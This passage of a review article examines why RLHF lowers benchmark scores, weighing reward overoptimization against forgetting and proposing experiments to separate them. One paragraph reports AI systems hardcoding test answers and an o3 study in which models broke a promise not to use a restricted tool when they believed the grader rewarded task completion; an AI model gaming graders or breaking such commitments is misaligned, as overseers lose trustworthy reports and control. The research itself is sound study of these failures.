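where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Allowing much more divergence than the data supports brings no further quality and risks overoptimization.

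Aouad and colleagues derived the rule by treating optimization as picking the best of many normally distributed rewards using only pairwise comparisons. They then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although log M accounted for almost as much.

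Taken literally, the rule implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they do not show whether the rule holds when training changes a model's weights.

### The same pattern with newer rewards

Overoptimization also occurs when a language model supplies the reward by grading answers against a checklist, now a standard method for tasks without a verifiable answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as a cheap judge to supply the reward. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

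In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The stronger judge's scores fell because the answers themselves had changed. They would not have fallen if the only problem had been that the weaker judge scored answers too high. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as being well organized but contained little information.

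Model size had a mixed effect. Late in medical training, the gap between the judges averaged 50 points for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and 40 points for the largest. But the cheap judge may just give weak answers higher scores than the other judge does. The fall from each model's peak is a better measure, and it did not shrink steadily with size. On science questions, it was 16 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 22 at 4 billion and 17 at 8 billion.

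Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the reward less complete, which is surprising given the incomplete-proxy explanation. At each training step, they ignored a random share of the criteria. When they ignored about half, the 8-billion-parameter model's late-training score on science questions rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. On the medical questions, the benefit disappeared when they ignored 60%.

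The omissions probably did little harm because they were temporary. Every criterion kept returning to the reward, and a template that satisfied only one criterion earned nothing on the steps that left that criterion out. For a similar reason, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell advise continuing to change the proxy.

True quality does not always fall after a peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but the gold reward mostly leveled off instead of falling. They attribute the leveling off to the KL penalty, which limited how far the models could move.

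*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a case in which an inaccurate proxy does no harm. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is off by the same amount, so the ranking of answers doesn't change and best-of-n sampling still picks the best one. Harm depends on whether the errors favor particular kinds of answers.

### Errors in a reward and omissions from it

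Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when errors in the reward cause a KL penalty to fail. They model the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise utility arbitrarily high. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model while being no more useful than that model.

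Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives some worthless stories a score of 1,000, and the starting model writes one in every 10,000 attempts. Raising that rate to one in 100 adds about 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.04. With a light tail, such large errors would be far rarer. If the starting model wrote those stories with probability e^(−1000), raising the rate to one in 100 would take a KL divergence of about 10, and the KL penalty would discourage it.

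Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that produced the best such input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence above 13.

Light tails and independent errors together should rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. The answers a proxy overrates most may have features that also make them bad, as the empty templates did.

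These results concern mismeasurement, since the reward includes all of an answer's true utility. An omission has a different structure. If utility is the quality of stories plus the quality of translations, and the reward covers only stories perfectly, then

error = reward − utility = −(quality of translations)

This error is the negative of what the reward omits, so it is not independent of utility, and the reassuring theorem does not apply. The heavy-tail result does not explain InstructGPT's loss either. In that result, optimization makes overrated answers more common, but this reward does not overrate bad translations, because it is the same whether the French is good or bad. Kwa and colleagues accordingly mention Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's competition for resources as a separate argument that extreme optimization can reduce utility.

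The two defects are not always distinct. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, where optimization reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They note that this resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, because a proxy can go wrong by failing to depend on something relevant. A reward model that omits factual accuracy, for example, also mismeasures the quality of an answer. The defects are easiest to tell apart when the omitted ability matters only on prompts that training never uses, such as French news articles.

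### Losses on and off the rewarded task

| | Overoptimization | Benchmark regression |
|---|---|---|
| What falls | The quality of answers on the rewarded task | Scores on other tasks, such as translation |
| Whether the reward model prefers the worse output | Yes | Not necessarily, and unknown for InstructGPT's translations |
| Whether better reward data helps | Usually, with diminishing returns | Directly only if the data covers the lost ability |

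Overoptimization requires a reward model that scores some worse answers above better ones, but a benchmark can regress without such errors. Training on stories can damage translation through shared weights even if the reward model would have ranked every translation correctly. If the reward model does prefer worse translations, best-of-n sampling on translation prompts should reveal it, since sampling doesn't change the weights and so can't cause forgetting.

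Better reward data is a well-tested remedy for overoptimization. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with a much stronger Claude model as the expert judge. When Qwen3-8B supplied the reward, overoptimization began within a few hundred steps. The best model from that run improved only 8% as much as one trained directly on the expert's scores.

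Ye and Benton then repeatedly retrained the proxy on the expert's written feedback about the latest stories. This raised the figure to about 80% with as little as a twentieth of the expert judgments that direct training needed, and to 100% with a third of them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from a larger dataset. When they kept the best of 64 answers, the share of the proxy gain not matched by the gold reward fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

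Each additional round of retraining the reward model helps less, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also notes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four.

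Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model on the language model's own outputs can even reinforce the errors the language model exploits. In their small experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

None of these improvements would directly protect InstructGPT's French. The pretraining text that restored much of it contained no human preferences between answers.

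### When a flawed reward lowers a benchmark score

A flaw in the reward can still cause a loss that looks like forgotten knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen-based one favored confident details, while the Llama-based one favored displays of diligence. Wang and colleagues then asked the trained models 300 factual questions:

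| Language model | Reward model | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT only) | 41% | 10% |
| | Qwen-based | 35% | 10% |
| | Llama-based | 21% | 67% |
| Llama | None (SFT only) | 35% | 21% |
| | Qwen-based | 30% | 10% |
| | Llama-based | 2% | 98% |

After training against the Llama-based reward model, the Llama model answered almost no questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Its accuracy fell from 35% to 2%, while the same starting model, trained on the same prompts against the other reward model, still got 30% right. This suggests that the difference came from what each reward model favored. The first model may still have had much of the knowledge that an ordinary benchmark would make it seem to have lost.

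This is the best evidence here that optimizing a flawed reward can produce a benchmark regression. It fits the trade-off form of the incomplete-proxy explanation, because a response could not both deflect a question and answer it, and the models gained reward by giving up correct answers.

The same experiment gives less support to the neglect form. Wang and colleagues also tested sycophancy by suggesting wrong answers to the models. The reward models gave about the same score whether or not a model followed the suggestion, so the reward did not discourage doing so. Yet among responses that committed to an answer, the tendency to follow the suggestion stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level. They conclude that training strengthens flaws that raise the reward, while flaws the reward fails to detect persist without growing.

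InstructGPT's translation loss could have had a similar cause if its reward favored a style of answer that carried over to translation prompts. However, solved examples helped PPO's translations only slightly, which counts against a purely stylistic problem. Wang and colleagues also used far smaller models than InstructGPT and did not test translation.

### Evidence that needs no benchmark regression

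Some evidence for the worry about proxies does not depend on falling benchmark scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task. According to the full paper,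 *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The growing difference suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to what it believed its grader rewarded, at least in the study's coding and honesty tests. Such a model could do well on every benchmark while pursuing the wrong objective.

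## Whether the losses shrink in larger and newer models

The losses should grow as models become stronger optimizers if an incomplete reward causes them, but shrink if forgetting does. This is because a larger network can store new behavior with less disturbance to old behavior, and better training methods should reduce that disturbance further.

Neither expectation is strict. A larger model does not necessarily optimize a reward more strongly, and Gao and colleagues found that language model size had little effect on overoptimization. Newer training also rewards more kinds of tasks, which should reduce the losses under either explanation.

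### Opposite trends in 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and tested each one before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. Small models got worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every zero-shot test except a set of trivia questions, and held steady on few-shot tests. The change from loss to gain came at about 10 billion parameters.

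Anthropic did this without mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning. Its RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that had already trained on Python, although the RLHF data contained no code. Programming therefore improved even though the reward did not target it, probably because the models became better at following instructions in general.

Bai and colleagues, citing earlier research, suggest that large models did well partly because they forget less. Harmon and colleagues point out that this research covered models with up to about 100 million parameters, and that a later study of models with 1 to 7 billion found more forgetting in the larger ones.

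Two features of Anthropic's study favored its larger models. People had mostly compared answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback suited models of that size best. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the options, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. The study's seven benchmarks did not include translation or SQuAD, where InstructGPT's scores fell most.

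A forum post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, cites Anthropic's result as evidence that RLHF makes models more capable on balance, but concedes that the trend with model size may not continue. One commenter replied that a gain in average usefulness does not make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. A model can also improve on average while getting much worse at particular tasks.

OpenAI's results show a different pattern. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at three sizes, and this table gives the points each version lost relative to GPT-3 of the same size:

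| Test | Prompt | SFT 1.3B | SFT 6B | SFT 175B | PPO 1.3B | PPO 6B | PPO 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 15.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| | few-shot | 12.2 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 5.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| | few-shot | 6.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 4.4 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
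| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

On SQuADv2, the loss from ordinary fine-tuning by imitation shrank as models grew, while the zero-shot loss after optimizing a reward with PPO tripled. This fits the incomplete-proxy explanation. OpenAI also used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model at every size, so its largest language model was about 29 times the size of the reward model.

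But the PPO models all finished with nearly the same zero-shot score on SQuADv2: 45.4, 47.4 and 43.7, from smallest to largest. The largest model lost the most because it started highest. The similar final scores suggest that a shared way of answering limited all three models, regardless of how well they could read. For example, the prompt told models to reply "Not in background" when the passage didn't contain the answer. A model that said this in its own words would have earned little or no credit.

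The other tests give less support to the trend of losses growing with model size. Zero-shot DROP losses also grew with size after SFT, so the reward cannot be the only reason they grew after PPO. The zero-shot translation loss did not grow steadily; it was 35%, 28% and 38% of GPT-3's score at the three model sizes. With pretraining text mixed in, the largest model had the smallest zero-shot loss on SQuADv2. Size alone therefore does not determine whether RLHF does more or less damage.

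### Counting the answers that changed

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, counting the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and they subtract an estimate of the losses due to chance. For questions with k options, the estimate is

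chance losses = (share wrong before) / (k − 1) × (share wrong after)

Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of answers going from right to wrong and none going the other way. Before training, it got 20% wrong. Random guesses are wrong three times as often as they are right, so another 6.7% of its answers were probably lucky guesses. Multiplying 6.7% by the 30% it got wrong afterwards gives 2%. Subtracting that from the 10% leaves 8% as real forgetting. The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.

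The correction is probably too small. A model that is still guessing would miss 75% of those lucky questions the second time, not 30%, so an unchanged model with 80% accuracy would seem to forget 3.7% of the questions even after the correction. Real models guess more consistently than this. INTELLECT-2, which reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Losses of 2% or 3% are therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

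The next table gives the range across models for each kind of training, as a percentage of all questions after the correction:

| Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a chat model, small dataset | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
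| Reasoning training, from a chat model, large dataset | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Most of these losses are low to moderate, and much smaller than Harmon and colleagues had expected from research on forgetting. The worst losses came from narrow training. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, went from right to wrong on 28.8% of all questions, more than half of those it had previously answered correctly. Some of the errors in such models were in the form of the answer. For example, models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside Python programs or replied with a number when the test required a letter.

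Larger models generally forgot less. After instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters lost 8.5% of the questions and the one with 32 billion lost 6.7%. The larger model could answer more questions before tuning, so the drop was steeper as a share of those questions, from 17% to 9%. In a family of models trained on a small set of worked reasoning examples, the loss fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. Losses from further pretraining on code showed no clear trend with model size.

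The totals hide large differences between subjects. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after instruction tuning:

| Subject | Score before | Score after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 78.9 | 62.1 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 69.4 | 61.3 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 | 80.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| All subjects | 72.3 | 74.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

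The overall score rose by 2 points, while the culture score fell by almost 17. The loss in culture was 11.7% at 3 billion parameters and between 14.0% and 16.5% at the three larger sizes, so it did not shrink as models grew. The scores and the changes are corrected for guessing separately, so they do not add up exactly.

The "culture" label is broader than the two tests it covers, one on whether statements about sports are plausible and one on recommending films. The knowledge group includes counting objects as well as general facts. Harmon and colleagues grouped tests that showed similar patterns of forgetting, which makes the differences between groups look sharper.

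The prompts may also explain part of the culture loss. Prompts for pretrained models included solved examples to show the answer format, while prompts for instruction-tuned models did not. Culture losses were often smaller when both versions were chat models and received the same kind of prompt. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a small reasoning dataset, lost 3.7% of the culture questions and gained 7.5%.

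Harmon and colleagues did not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the reward contributed. They also did not have any model write a translation, so the ability that suffered most clearly in InstructGPT remains unmeasured in these newer models.

### Training in many stages

Developers now often train a model in stages, such as mathematics, then code, then safety. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a pipeline in which each stage has its own prompts and reward. An ability rewarded in one stage can therefore go unrewarded in the next, so these pipelines are a natural place to look for the damage that both explanations predict.

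The reported losses are mostly mild. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter model through a sequence of reinforcement learning stages, one of which was RLHF. They report that these stages rarely lower scores in subjects trained earlier and sometimes raise them. But regressions can appear as the tasks grow in number and complexity, so they added a distillation stage, in which the model learns to match the best earlier version of itself in each subject.

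NVIDIA had also released another model trained from the same pretrained model by a different method. The new model beat it on nearly every benchmark used to test both. The two exceptions were a test of tool use and translation from English into other languages, where the new model scored 84.1 and the other 86.2. This comparison doesn't measure forgetting, because neither model is an earlier version of the other.

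*GLM-5* (2026) warns that training on one objective after another can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities, and it also uses distillation at the end to restore them. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a similar remedy over five training stages. Penalizing departures from the previous stage's model raised the final average by 3.8 points compared with training on the stages in sequence. Safety improved most, by 9.4 points, while logic, mathematics and code each improved by about 3 points.

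Without that remedy, the losses were concentrated in a few tests and grew over the later stages. Some were formatting errors. The scoring program for MuSR, a reasoning test, reads only a line containing "answer." and the name of an option, so much of the apparent forgetting there came from models that left the line out.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies how, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model can start failing problems it had previously mastered, even though those problems are still in the training set and still earn reward. Forgetting explains these losses more easily than an incomplete reward does, because the reward still covers the problems the model now fails. The paper proposes returning to mastered problems as training continues.

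### Repeated rounds of preference training

Companies often collect new preferences on a model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. If each round did a little damage, it could add up over many rounds.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a small regression in the third of five successive versions that Meta trained with RLHF. That version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems. Up to that point, Meta had trained each version only on answers sampled from the one before. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the model's output, not from a benchmark score, and they treated it as forgetting. They did not establish whether the reward model had also undervalued rhyme.

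Many rounds of feedback do not always mean many successive updates to the same weights. Anthropic collected new feedback roughly every week, but Bai and colleagues trained a new model each time instead of continuing from the last one. Damage to the weights in one round therefore could not carry over to the next, although a gap in the feedback could.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a social chatbot at Meta. Seven of the eight generations deployed after the public launch increased users' engagement, and the rate at which the chatbot followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. Many rounds of preference training can evidently keep improving what a company is optimizing for. But these figures measure progress on Meta's goals for the product, so they do not show what happened to abilities that its users rarely needed.

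Successive rounds can also conflict if they reward different things. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models on harmlessness and then helpfulness, or in the reverse order, and measured how strongly each model favored the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training on helpfulness second weakened the preference for harmless answers by 24%, while training on harmlessness second weakened the preference for helpful answers by 69%. The pattern was different for verbosity and coherence, so the effect of a second round on the first varies.

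Helpfulness and harmlessness are a special case because refusing a request can be harmless but unhelpful, so a loss in one may be a real trade-off for a gain in the other. But this conflict was weaker in Anthropic's larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at predicting which answer people found more helpful fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

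Few studies have directly measured general abilities over many rounds of RLHF. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026) argues that researchers have documented the alignment tax for single rounds, but not how it accumulates or how rare abilities decline. It proposes an experiment to measure both on an open model.

### Abilities that developers do not test

Developers test many versions of a model, repair the regressions they find and release the version that does best. OpenAI, for instance, chose the weight on pretraining text in InstructGPT's training by its effect on DROP and SQuADv2 scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues chose the models for their distillation stage by their benchmark scores in each subject. A small loss on a standard benchmark may therefore mean that training does little damage, or that the developer used that benchmark to adjust or choose the model.

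Choosing among models by their test scores reduces losses in an untested ability only to the extent that those losses tend to rise and fall with losses in a tested one. Suppose a company trains ten candidate models and releases the one that lost least on a translation test. If the candidates' losses are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 3, the released model will have lost only about 0.4 points on average. Suppose losses in rhyming have the same distribution, but nobody tests for them. If they are unrelated to the losses in translation, the released model will still have lost 5 points in rhyming on average. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected loss in rhyming is 2.7 points.

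Benchmarks are themselves a proxy for everything a developer wants to preserve. Better scores over time are real improvements in the tested abilities, but they are weaker evidence about untested ones. Thede and colleagues found the greatest deterioration in robustness and default behavior, which a test of factual knowledge would miss.

Under either explanation, a model may have losses that nobody has tested for. Llama 2's trouble with rhyme, for example, was found only because someone happened to read its poems. If the cause is forgetting, a broad remedy such as replay may protect abilities that nobody thought to list. If the cause is an incomplete reward, adding each regression to the objective after finding it does not protect against the undiscovered ones.

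## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

In InstructGPT's training, the reward, the weight updates and the distance from the starting model all increased together. The six experiments below vary each one separately. Researchers could run these experiments on any open model with a matching reward model, and related work has already produced partial results.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for an ability, such as French translation, that the reward omits and that declined in an ordinary RLHF run.

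| Experiment | Trade-off form | Neglect form | Forgetting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the starting model's answers by reward, without training | Scores fall as the choice widens | No consistent change | No change from forgetting |
| Train on a scrambled reward to the same KL divergence | Smaller loss than with the real reward | Similar loss | Similar loss |
| Add one ability to the reward | It holds, but others fall further | It holds, and others fall as before | It holds, and so do related abilities |
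| Prompt for the lost ability | May recover | May recover | May recover |
| Train for much longer | Falls toward a floor as the reward rises | Keeps drifting | Levels off, rebounds or erodes |
| Compare the reward and benchmark gradients | Opposed | Roughly unrelated | Opposed or unrelated |

The prompting experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and the longer-training and gradient experiments can only with extra controls. None of the six experiments cleanly separates neglect from forgetting, because in both cases training disturbs an ability that nothing maintains.

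### Choosing answers without changing the weights

In the first experiment, researchers sample many translations of each French sentence from the model as it was just before reinforcement learning, and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If BLEU falls as the number of candidates grows, the reward model is scoring worse translations higher, and forgetting can't be the cause because the weights haven't changed. If BLEU holds steady here but falls when PPO trains on the same reward, the drop comes from changing the weights.

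*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) comes close to this experiment, but with mathematics and science questions instead of translation. It used four public reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers to each question from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to answers chosen without a reward model. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

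| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 cases. The drop on MMLU was about the size of its margin of error, so the only clear loss was on GSM8K with the smallest reward model. That reward model sometimes scored wrong answers above correct ones, as the trade-off form requires. The other three usually scored correct answers higher, so if training on them lowered benchmark accuracy, higher rewards for wrong answers would be an unlikely cause.

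A good result here does not guarantee that training is safe. Selection can only choose among answers the starting model already writes, but PPO can make very rare answers common. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always best for selection, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Selection would also miss a trade-off that arises only from changing the weights, such as competition for limited capacity.

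### Training on a scrambled reward

The second experiment keeps the PPO training but removes human preferences from the reward. Researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the comparisons, train a reward model on the result, and run PPO against it. The scores still vary from answer to answer, but they no longer reflect what people like. Researchers then compare the benchmark regressions with those from PPO against a reward model trained on the unswapped comparisons, at the same KL divergence on the training prompts.

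Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make five runs with each reward:

| Training | KL divergence | Average BLEU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38 | |
| Scrambled reward | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| Real reward | 10 | 26 | 12 |

Nine of the 12 points are lost even when there is no real preference to optimize for. Forgetting or neglect can explain that loss, but a trade-off cannot. The other 3 points depend on what people preferred, so they could reflect a trade-off.

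The significance of a 3-point difference depends on how much the runs vary. If BLEU has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs with the same reward, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95, and a 3-point difference is unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation is 4, the standard error is about 2.5, and the same difference would be only weak evidence of a real effect.

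Even a reliable difference would need a follow-up, because the real reward may push the weights more consistently in one direction and so cause more interference. The follow-up could use the real reward model to choose among the starting model's translations, without changing the weights. If that also lowered BLEU by about 3 points, the reward model's preference for worse translations could account for the difference. If BLEU did not change, changes to the weights would be the more likely cause.

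Stopping both runs at the same KL divergence hides any extra damage the real reward does by moving the model further, so researchers should also report the losses after equal numbers of updates. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between KL divergence and forgetting, so two runs with equal divergence may also differ for reasons unrelated to the reward.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) scrambled preferences in this way for DPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model trained on real preferences favored the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the one trained on scrambled preferences did so in 51%, which is about chance. But their weight changes were the same size and used similar directions. On a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04, the two models' strongest directions overlapped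 by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs on real preferences with different random seeds.

In this small model, most of the change in the weights had little to do with what people preferred. That fits the forgetting explanation, but Altaf did not report benchmark losses for the scrambled run. Half of that run's pairs were also still correct, so the two runs shared some training signal.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a related result in a toy digit-labelling task. They trained networks on two arbitrary sets of correct labels. One set gave a better balance of learning and forgetting, but forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence for both.

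### Why random scores make a poor control

A simpler control would give each answer a random score. A constant score would not work because a model does not change when every answer scores 0, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) confirmed.

But random scores can change a model a lot. When Shao and colleagues gave each answer a reward of 1 with 50% probability, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a set of MATH problems, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse.

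*Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations for the gains:

- **Clipping:** GRPO limits how much one update can change a probability. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit favors habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code.
- **Contamination:** Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
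- **Model strength:** a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for random scores to reward by accident.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation. They also trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo model on identical answers with identical random scores. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the accuracy of the answers cannot be the whole explanation either.

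The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

A random reward could raise a benchmark score and hide forgetting. Researchers should at least start every run from the same checkpoint with the same prompts, and repeat the comparison on several model families.

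Adding random noise to the weights is an even worse control. Altaf added noise to each weight matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the change from its real post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the chat model produced by the real change scored 64.5%. In *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026), a far smaller random change, with a relative size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the first 14 layers, lowered GSM8K by 1.5 points and MMLU by 0.9 but raised instruction-following by 1.3. The harm a change does depends heavily on its direction, so we can learn little about the effect of a reward by comparing changes of equal size.

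### Adding one ability to the reward

In the third experiment, researchers add translation quality to the reward and train again. Translation should improve under any explanation, so the informative results are the scores for abilities that the reward still omits, such as reading comprehension.

The trade-off form predicts that protecting one attribute will reduce the remaining one further, as the social media feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper illustrates. When revenue and engagement reach 5 each, diversity and well-being are also at 5. If the designers instead require diversity to stay at 7, the budget of 100 leaves only √(100 − 25 − 25 − 49), or 1, for well-being.

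If the trade-off form is right, protecting translation should make reading comprehension fall further at any given level of the original reward. If the neglect form is right, reading comprehension should fall about as much as before. If the forgetting explanation is right, reading comprehension could fall less, because practice at translation also maintains the weights that the two abilities share.

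The new reward requires translation prompts, which also give the model practice at translating. A second run should use the same prompts but score the answers with the original reward model. If that run preserves translation performance almost as well, most of the protection came from the prompts. This would favor forgetting over neglect, though not decisively if the run has a KL penalty, because applying the penalty to translation prompts also makes the objective protect translation.

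*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a Qwen model to put less weight on power as a value and measured how much the model's other values shifted. With both SFT and DPO, the side effects formed a regular pattern as the target value changed. The balance between intended change and side effects differed between the two methods, so the size of a side effect depends partly on the training method. The study concerns values, so it does not show whether protecting translation would harm reading.

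*SAVeR²* (2026) trains on safety and reasoning together, with a separate reward for each. It finds that adding the safety reward can still harm reasoning when the two objectives require conflicting changes to the weights. Rewarding an ability therefore does not fully protect it, so researchers should check that translation performance did not decline before interpreting the other scores.

### Prompting for the lost ability

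The fourth experiment tries to recover translation with clearer instructions, worked examples or brief retraining on other material. If translation returns, the model still had the ability, but it could have stopped using it because a reward for chatty answers suppressed it or because interference hid it without any reward. If translation does not return, the cause is also unclear. A better prompt might have worked, and long training that trades translation for reward could erase the ability as thoroughly as forgetting.

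*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless uses recovery to diagnose the cause. It calls suppressed knowledge alignment tax and destroyed knowledge forgetting, and gives four rules for telling them apart:

| Check | Forgetting | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| Run the base model on the failed task | It succeeds, and the trained model fails completely | No rule given |
| Try careful prompting | No rule given | The ability returns |
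| Measure perplexity on pretraining text | It rises sharply | It stays stable |
| Give a few solved examples | Even many do not help | The ability returns |

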